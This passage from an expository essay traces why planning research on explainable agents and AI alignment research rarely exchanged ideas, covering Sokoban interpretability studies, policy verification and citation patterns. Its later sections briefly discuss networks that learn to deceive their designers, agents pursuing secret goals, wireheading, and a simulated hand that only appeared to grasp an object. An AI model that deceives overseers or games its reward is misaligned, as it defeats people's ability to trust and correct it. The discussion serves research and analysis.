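In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act at random or cannot see the whole state, provided δ is below one half. For deterministic agents in a fully visible environment, Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work, such as having the robot choose between succeeding r times in a row and failing on its next attempt. A robot with an accurate model of its wheels should prefer 21 successes to one failure, but one failure to 22 successes. That switch alone shows that the probability of success on each attempt is between 0.897 and 0.901.

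Cifuentes's proof also makes the theorem look less impressive. The goals have no deadline, so after the first action an agent can act at random and still do as well as possible. It only needs to know which of the two outcomes is more likely. An agent could therefore have a world model in this sense without knowing how to get anywhere efficiently. Cifuentes points out that the result might no longer hold if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

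Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that an agent plans with its world model. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it does.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a good test of planning because one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it by reinforcement learning alone, without a model of the game. The network did so well, especially with extra time to compute, that they suspected it was planning.

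Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a copy with 1.29 million parameters and looked for the plan in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it plays. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from these numbers. One probe predicted which way the network would next push a box from each square. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time for pushes up to 50 steps ahead.

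A probe may find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activations to make the probe predict a different direction. The box then moved in the new direction in 49 per cent of cases on average. Edits often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box. With those edits excluded, at least one alternative direction worked in 82.5 per cent of cases. Edits to the player's planned movements worked only 7 per cent of the time.

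In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activations so that it would plan to take the long one. Edits to the last layer worked for 98.8 per cent of the player's routes and 80.6 per cent of the boxes' routes. Random edits of the same size worked for 28 and 4 per cent, respectively.

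The two groups disagreed about how the network finds its plan. Bush and colleagues saw signs that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drops routes that turn out to be blocked. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares the values of competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in that sense.

A closer look at the weights supported parts of both views. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box or the player will move right from that square. Some weights extend a route by one square at a time, from the boxes and from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route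 and erase its last few steps. Stronger routes also suppress weaker ones. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

The weights that extend a route also encode how each move changes a position, so they are part of a learned transition model. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

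These studies can explain behaviour that no description of the game could. At the start of a level, the network often walks in circles, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times. Circling gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes a push it cannot undo. To an observer, it looks as pointless as the robot tucking its arm. A STRIPS model of Sokoban does not contain the reason for it either, because circling changes nothing on the board.

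The Sokoban networks do not write reasoning traces, so the studies could not compare a stated plan with the plan in the activations. Such a comparison requires reading the plan from the activations and editing them to confirm that the network acts on it. The studies did both, but this was easier than it would be in a language model. Each position in the network's channels corresponds to a square on the board, and the researchers could guess that the network would keep track of moves and pushes. The plan of an agent that edits software has no such obvious layout, and the language model QwQ-32B has about 25,000 times as many parameters as the Sokoban networks.

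### Proving that a network stays safe

Researchers do not always need to know how a network plans. If they can prove that it never does anything unsafe, its reasons matter less. The simplest kind of proof looks at one decision at a time. For a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, a program asks whether

there is an x in X with f(x) in Y.

X might contain every sensor reading possible when an obstacle is straight ahead, allowing for noise, and Y every output that makes the robot drive forward. The program turns the network and the question into a set of logical constraints. If no x satisfies them all, the robot will never drive into an obstacle it sees ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this the most mature kind of verification. It needs no model of the world, but someone has to know which actions are unsafe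 in which situations, and a series of individually harmless actions could still lead to disaster.

Planning researchers have tried to prove that a policy never reaches an unsafe state, however many steps it takes. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Vinzent and colleagues (2022), who tested it on standard planning problems with added safety conditions and unpredictable actions. The user provides a list of yes-or-no statements, and the program groups states with the same answers. It connects one group to another if, in at least one state of the first group, the policy would choose an action that could lead to the second. The policy is safe if no chain of connections leads from the starting state's group to a group containing an unsafe state.

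Grouping states can create chains that the network could never follow, so a chain that leads to an unsafe state may be a false alarm. But if no chain leads to an unsafe state, this proves that the network never reaches one. The program ignores actions that the network never chooses, and it performed better than a version that considered every action. But it needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task, and most of its shortcuts work only for networks with ReLUs, a common type of unit.

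Many policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles these by dividing the states into regions and calculating upper and lower limits on the probability of each action in each region. Suppose a robot has a 1 to 3 per cent chance of turning towards a ledge at every step in a region. The chance that it does so at least once in ten steps there is at most 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) also checks a policy against a model of the environment, but does not need to translate the network into equations, so it works with any architecture as long as the policy depends only on the current state.

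Methods like these could give a learned policy a guarantee much like the one Weld and Etzioni gave their planner in 1994. The unsafe states would be those that violate a dont-disturb constraint. Like theirs, this guarantee would hold only if the formal model lists everything that each action changes. Running the policy on a real disk could expose a gap in the model, such as a missing effect of deleting a junction, but only if someone thought to include a junction in the test.

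### From small systems to language-model agents

The methods need different information and produce different things:

| Method | What people supply | What it finds | Is it true of the network? | Largest system tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling with concept classifiers | Concepts, a simulator | Individual preconditions and costs | Only if the agent reasons correctly with the same model | Two Atari screens and small Sokoban levels, with no trained agent |
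| Capability queries | Concepts, a simulator | What the agent can do, and when | Yes, under the stated assumptions | Four grid games, with hand-written policies |
| Choices between goals | Names for the states, an agent that accepts any goal | Transition probabilities | Yes, but the agent may not plan with them | 20 states and 5 actions |
| Probes and edits | Likely concepts, the weights | The plan and part of the dynamics | Yes, since edits change behaviour | 1.29 million parameters |
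| Verification over many steps | A model of the task, a safety condition, usually the weights | A proof or a possible violation | Yes, if the model of the task is correct | Adapted planning problems |

Only the probes come close to explaining why an agent acts as it does, and even they do not identify its goal. The Sokoban researchers already knew the goal because they had chosen the reward. Richens and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, in which finding a policy, a goal or a world model requires the other two. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal, and their algorithm uses a policy and a set of goals to find a world model. If an agent is secretly pursuing some other goal, its choices between the offered goals may be poor evidence about the world, because the algorithm's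 error bound holds only if the agent is trying to achieve the goals it was offered.

Language-model agents are far larger than anything in the table, but they accept goals in ordinary language, so researchers could offer them choices without first building a vocabulary. If a coding agent lists its assumptions in a review tool like Waypoint, a choice between two tasks could even test one it left out.

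Suppose developers want to know whether a coding agent understands junctions. They could let it choose between deleting a junction, which counts as success if the files in the linked folder survive, and taking a gamble that succeeds half the time. An agent that chooses to delete the junction evidently expects the files to survive, and the developers learn this before it deletes anything. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm can recover mistaken beliefs like this one if the agent acts consistently with its own model of the world, but they leave versions that work on large systems to future research.

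## Why some ideas crossed between the communities and others did not

Alignment researchers have used very few of the planning methods described so far. Planning researchers have borrowed more from alignment, but mostly since about 2022. Several explanations are plausible, and they can be tested against who cited whom, who worked in both fields, and which ideas those people took with them.

### Reference lists

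Three publications from Kambhampati's laboratory show how little alignment research the human-aware planners cited in their early years. The printed version of Kambhampati's 2018 address cited none of the alignment papers of 2016 and 2017. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) cited 67 works, none from the alignment literature. The 2022 book by Sreedharan and colleagues has a bibliography of 93 entries, which does not include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design, or Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper.

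These gaps are less striking than they look, because all three publications come from one laboratory, and 38 of the book's 93 references share at least one author with it. The survey was limited to six pages and covered only explanations of plans. Its authors had read machine-learning research, including papers on explaining deep reinforcement-learning agents that play Atari games, but apparently did not consider alignment part of their subject.

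Model reconciliation dates from 2017, so Amodei and colleagues could not have cited it in their 2016 agenda. They mentioned the 1994 paper in one sentence. Later researchers had more opportunity to cite this work, but Krakovna and colleagues did not cite the 1994 paper in their work on side effects, and Kim and colleagues did not cite model reconciliation in their work on explanation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cited expectation alignment, but only to explain why they could not use it.

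Alignment researchers paid some attention to symbolic AI. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites a 2005 paper on building ethical robots with deontic logic (a formal logic of obligation and permission) and a 2017 paper on representing ethical principles in a declarative framework.

Planners began to cite alignment research in 2022. Klassen and colleagues introduced them to the problem of side effects, using the broken vase example from Amodei and colleagues and citing five papers on side effects in Markov decision processes. They also used an example that Stuart Russell had given on Canadian public radio, in which a robot told to fetch coffee kills everyone in the queue. In the same year, Sreedharan and Kambhampati proposed restating value alignment in terms of human-aware planning.

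### Different search terms

Researchers can also miss each other's work because they use different words. The title of the 1994 paper, *The First Law of Robotics*, contains neither "planning" nor "side effects". This may be one reason Klassen and colleagues did not cite it, although it appeared at the same conference.

A literature search can reproduce the divide between the communities. For *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, a review of research on AI systems that model people, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) searched an academic database for papers from 2020 to 2023, using "human", "plan" and words such as "aware", "compatible" and "modeling". They found 312 papers and kept 46. Their review covered AAAI, IJCAI, ICAPS and the European conference ECAI, but not NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences. It therefore could not have included a NeurIPS paper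 on assistance games, even one that modelled people carefully.

Tulli and colleagues also distinguish "human-aware" AI from "human-compatible" AI, a term they associate with safety and ethics. They use "human-compatible" for the problems that researchers work on and "human-aware" for a way of designing systems. One system could therefore be both, but a researcher who searched for only one of the terms might not find it.

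### A study of co-authorship

The closest available measurement of such a divide concerns a different pair of communities, AI safety and AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then looked at who had co-written them, and report that 83 per cent of collaborations were within one community.

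They also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels in the same network, the figure was 21.5 per cent.

The divide is real, but the 83 per cent figure may exaggerate it. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 2,328 had work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that the two communities depend on a few people to connect them. The 1 per cent of authors with the most connections were on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 53 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration would exist without the divide.

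The study does not measure citations, and it leaves out ICAPS and IJCAI, where planning researchers publish much of their work. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that safety and ethics researchers can publish at the same large conferences and still coauthor mostly within their own communities.

Alignment researchers see similar gaps within their own field. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls for shared conferences, journals and terminology to bring together researchers who study models' behaviour and those who study models' internal representations. If alignment researchers have trouble following each other's work, it is not surprising that few of them follow planning research.

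### People who worked on both sides

Anca Dragan's work appears in both literatures. The bibliography of the human-aware planning book lists five of her publications, all on robot motion or human-robot interaction. *AI Alignment* cites her work on learning from people's physical corrections to a robot and on recommender systems that change what their users want. She also co-wrote the papers on the off-switch game and inverse reward design.

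Dragan's work on both subjects uses some of the same mathematics, since the legibility formula and inverse reward design both use an exponential formula to model people as roughly rational. But the legibility formula has stayed in robotics and planning. When Dragan and many others proposed monitoring the reasoning traces of language models in 2025, they asked whether a person could read the text, not how quickly it revealed a goal.

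Sarath Sreedharan moved in the other direction, from human-aware planning to alignment. Sreedharan was a doctoral student at Arizona State when the book was written and was at Colorado State University by 2024. Sreedharan co-wrote the 2022 proposal to restate value alignment, as well as *Goal Alignment*, *Expectation Alignment* and most of the follow-up papers. The attempt to bring M^R_h, the human's model of the agent, into alignment research therefore depends heavily on Sreedharan and a few collaborators.

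Christian Muise connects two groups of planners. Muise worked with Kambhampati's laboratory on explanation and wrote the 2022 paper on side effects with Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith. Klassen and McIlraith were both at the University of Toronto and its Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. McIlraith had worked on explanation in planning since at least 2011, so in the 2022 paper established planners were taking up a problem from alignment.

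The planners also knew some of the people whose work overlapped with theirs. In the book's acknowledgements, Sreedharan and colleagues thank Daniel Weld, who wrote the 1994 paper with Etzioni, and Been Kim of Google for conversations about human-AI interaction. They also cite Kim's 2018 method for testing how a network uses concepts that people understand. Three years after the book came out, Kim and colleagues proposed that language models should explain themselves by modelling the user, but did not cite model reconciliation.

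The two groups also had similar ideas about more capable systems. In their conclusion, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an AI system with concepts unknown to people might have to teach them those concepts before it could explain a decision. Kim and colleagues later gave the example of a chess program that teaches a player a strategy no human has used. They may have arrived at this independently, since it follows from assuming that a system knows more than its user. The two groups had personal contact, but it did not lead to a citation.

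### Funding and institutions

The planners' funding came largely from the US military. Sreedharan and colleagues thank the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army Research Laboratory. They say they first became interested in teams of people and AI systems through a Navy-funded project with Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University. This may help explain why their favourite example is a robot that takes orders from a commander and shares the commander's goal.

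Alignment researchers had other sources of money, but DARPA had a connection to both communities. It helped fund the first paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and ran the explainable AI programme that Chakraborti and colleagues call a "great catalyst" for research on explanation.

AAAI gave both communities a place to meet. Kambhampati called for human-aware AI as AAAI president, and four years later Selman (2022) argued in *Presidential Address* that AI needed to combine data-driven and knowledge-driven methods with human feedback to produce "human-aligned" systems. AAAI later created an alignment track, but its separate tracks also let authors keep to their own reviewers. Planners also had a link to the people who debated AI safety through Kambhampati, a founding board member of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies set up to discuss the responsible use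 of AI.

### The need for explicit models

The simplest explanation for why some ideas did not cross is technical. The 1994 safety test needs a list of what each action changes, and model reconciliation needs two models to compare, but a trained network comes with neither. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a similar reason for not using expectation alignment, which requires the user's own model of the environment.

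Assistance games are evidence against this explanation. In the original game, both players know how every action changes the world, which is the kind of knowledge a network lacks. Alignment researchers have still worked on these games for ten years. Some early agents that avoided side effects also relied on a perfect simulator. Alignment researchers were evidently willing to study methods that needed a model and look for ways to remove that requirement later.

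A narrower version of the explanation fits better. The planning ideas that crossed least tend to require estimating what the user believes about the agent.

| Idea | Began in | Did the other community use it? | Needs a model of how actions work | Needs the user's beliefs about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints of the safe planner | Planning | Cited, not used | Yes | No |
| Penalties for side effects | Machine learning | Yes | Some versions | No |
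| Legible motion | Robotics | In planning, but not for language models | Only the costs | In part |
| Assistance games | Machine learning | Yes, as a point of comparison | Yes | No |
| Model reconciliation | Planning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expectation alignment | Planning | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

Information about what users believe is difficult to collect. Sreedharan and colleagues write that a robot could learn a person's own goals and abilities by watching them, but that M^R_h, the person's model of the robot, usually takes more effort to learn. The person has to give feedback on the robot's behaviour or describe the whole plan they expected. Alignment researchers could easily learn what people preferred by asking them to compare video clips, but they had no equally easy way to learn what people believed about an agent.

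Six ideas are too few to prove this, and the safe planner is an exception because its constraints do not require anyone's beliefs. This account also applies only to algorithms. Kim and colleagues did not need M^R_h in a planning language to use the idea that an explanation should leave the listener with no better alternative in mind.

### Cooperative and deceptive agents

Human-aware planners mostly assume an agent wants to help. Sreedharan and colleagues say they focus mainly on cooperative scenarios. Tulli and colleagues list three roles a person can have in a conflict with an AI system: an attacker who undermines it, a rival who competes with it, and a target of its actions. They set these roles aside to concentrate on collaboration.

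Alignment researchers grew more concerned about models that deceive people, and a deceptive model's explanations may be worthless. This is partly why many of them chose to examine a network's internals or monitor its reasoning traces instead of improving the explanations it gives.

But this explanation fails for the earlier years. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with accidents in 2016, and the robot in their example breaks a vase because the vase is in the way. Assistance games are at least as cooperative as human-aware planning, because the robot and the person share the same reward. If alignment researchers had rejected every method that assumed a cooperative agent, they would have rejected these games too.

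The planners also considered deception. Sreedharan and colleagues' book has a chapter on hiding goals and telling lies, and they warn that agents able to model people's beliefs could manipulate people's trust. In the concluding chapter, they consider AI systems that surpass people at almost every task. They worry that white lies told to improve a team's results could lead towards wireheading, in which an agent secures its reward by interfering with whatever determines it.

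However, planning researchers and alignment researchers were mostly concerned with different kinds of deception. A deceptive planner hides its goal because someone programmed it to, and its designer can look up the real goal. Alignment researchers worry that a network may learn to deceive people, including its designers, when nobody asked it to. The planning formulas describe what a deceptive agent would do, but a developer cannot use them to find out whether a particular network is deceptive.

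### Small test problems

Planning researchers often tested their methods on very small problems, and the original search for explanations could be slow even on those. A machine-learning researcher might reasonably have doubted that such methods would ever work for a large network.

However, alignment researchers also started with small problems, such as gridworlds for studying side effects and assistance games with few possible goals. Other alignment researchers still built on this work.

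Some planning researchers also built systems for realistic tasks. RADAR, from Kambhampati's laboratory, helps a commander plan how to fight a fire and explains the steps it suggests. The commander can reject any correction that seems wrong, and RADAR then changes its own model and plans again. Another system, D3WA+, helps chatbot designers find out why their design does not produce the conversation they expected. It won the best demonstration award at ICAPS 2020. Neither system involves a learned policy, but both address tasks much more complex than stacking blocks.

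The methods scaled differently afterwards. Turner and colleagues moved from gridworlds to SafeLife, and Laidlaw and colleagues built a far larger assistance game in Minecraft. Researchers used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, then language models. Planning researchers have made model reconciliation faster, but most programs still use blind search. Scale may therefore explain why alignment researchers did not adopt model reconciliation in the 2020s, but it does not explain why they paid little attention to it at first.

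### Separate communities

Alignment was also growing quickly, so many people working on it were new to the subject. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research on AI safety from 2015 onwards. Newcomers from machine learning would naturally start with recent machine-learning papers. Planners had their own conferences, where they could learn about explanation without hearing of alignment. This would explain why the two communities rarely cited each other, whether or not their ideas were technically compatible.

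The strongest evidence against this explanation is that planning researchers overlooked work from their own field. Klassen and colleagues did not cite Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper, although both papers appeared at AAAI. They may have missed it because so much time had passed and it used different terms.

Publishing in the other community's venue did not help much either. Mechergui and Sreedharan presented *Expectation Alignment* at NeurIPS in 2024, but Sreedharan and collaborators have still done most of the follow-up work. This may change, as the paper is recent. So far, its reception suggests that reaching a new audience does not spread a method if readers cannot apply it to the systems they study.

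The separation between the communities explains missing citations better than it explains missing methods. Kim and colleagues could easily have cited model reconciliation, but they could not have run its search on a language model.

### Distrust of hand-written knowledge

Machine-learning researchers might also have ignored planning because they did not think people should write an agent's knowledge by hand. The two communities preferred different methods. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, the agenda of the workshop on explainable planning described model-based methods as "arguably better suited" to explanation than learned ones. Many machine-learning researchers saw the effort of writing models by hand as a problem that learning could solve.

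Amodei, Krakovna and their colleagues objected more specifically to using hand-written knowledge as rules about side effects. They argued that such rules are never complete and that strict ones cannot handle trade-offs. Weld and Etzioni had acknowledged the trade-off problem themselves.

Alignment researchers were also willing to write rules in ordinary language. *AI Alignment* cites a 2022 paper on constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and a language model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. It also cites the papers on deontic logic and declarative ethics. But alignment researchers avoided describing every action's preconditions and effects, which is hard to do for a chatbot that can discuss any subject.

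This manual work also limited the planners. Klassen and colleagues pointed out that problems designed by hand left few opportunities for side effects, so although hand-written models made plans easy to explain, they also made some failures hard to notice.

### The case that little was lost

Perhaps alignment researchers did not adopt the planning ideas because they had little use for them. Weld and Etzioni's planner could guarantee safety only if it was given the state of the world and the effects of every action. An alignment researcher who studied their paper in 2016 would still have needed a method for agents that lacked this information. Researchers had developed one by 2018, and it also covered damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

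The argument is even stronger for M^R_h. Planners have not found a reliable way to learn what an ordinary user believes about an agent, so alignment researchers would still have had to solve that problem. They trained useful language models on human preferences without representing those beliefs, and these models can now notice some of a user's misconceptions during a conversation. The idea that an explainer should consider what the listener knows was also available outside planning. Kim and colleagues found it in cognitive science and research on teaching, so citing the planners might have changed nothing.

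This is convincing for the algorithms but less so for the planners' questions, which do not depend on STRIPS. A developer who collects people's preferences can also ask what they thought the agent was doing, and whether they would still approve if they knew what it had actually done. The simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object shows why the answers could matter. OpenAI's researchers noticed that problem, but such problems are harder to notice when an agent has worked on a large software project for hours and the user sees only a summary.

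Planning researchers may have lost more by not reading alignment research. For years, their explanation methods took the agent's goal as given, so a planning system could flawlessly explain a plan that the user would never have wanted. Amodei and colleagues described the danger of incomplete objectives in 2016. Klassen, Sreedharan and their colleagues took it up in 2022, although planning researchers could have read about it in their own conference proceedings since 1994.
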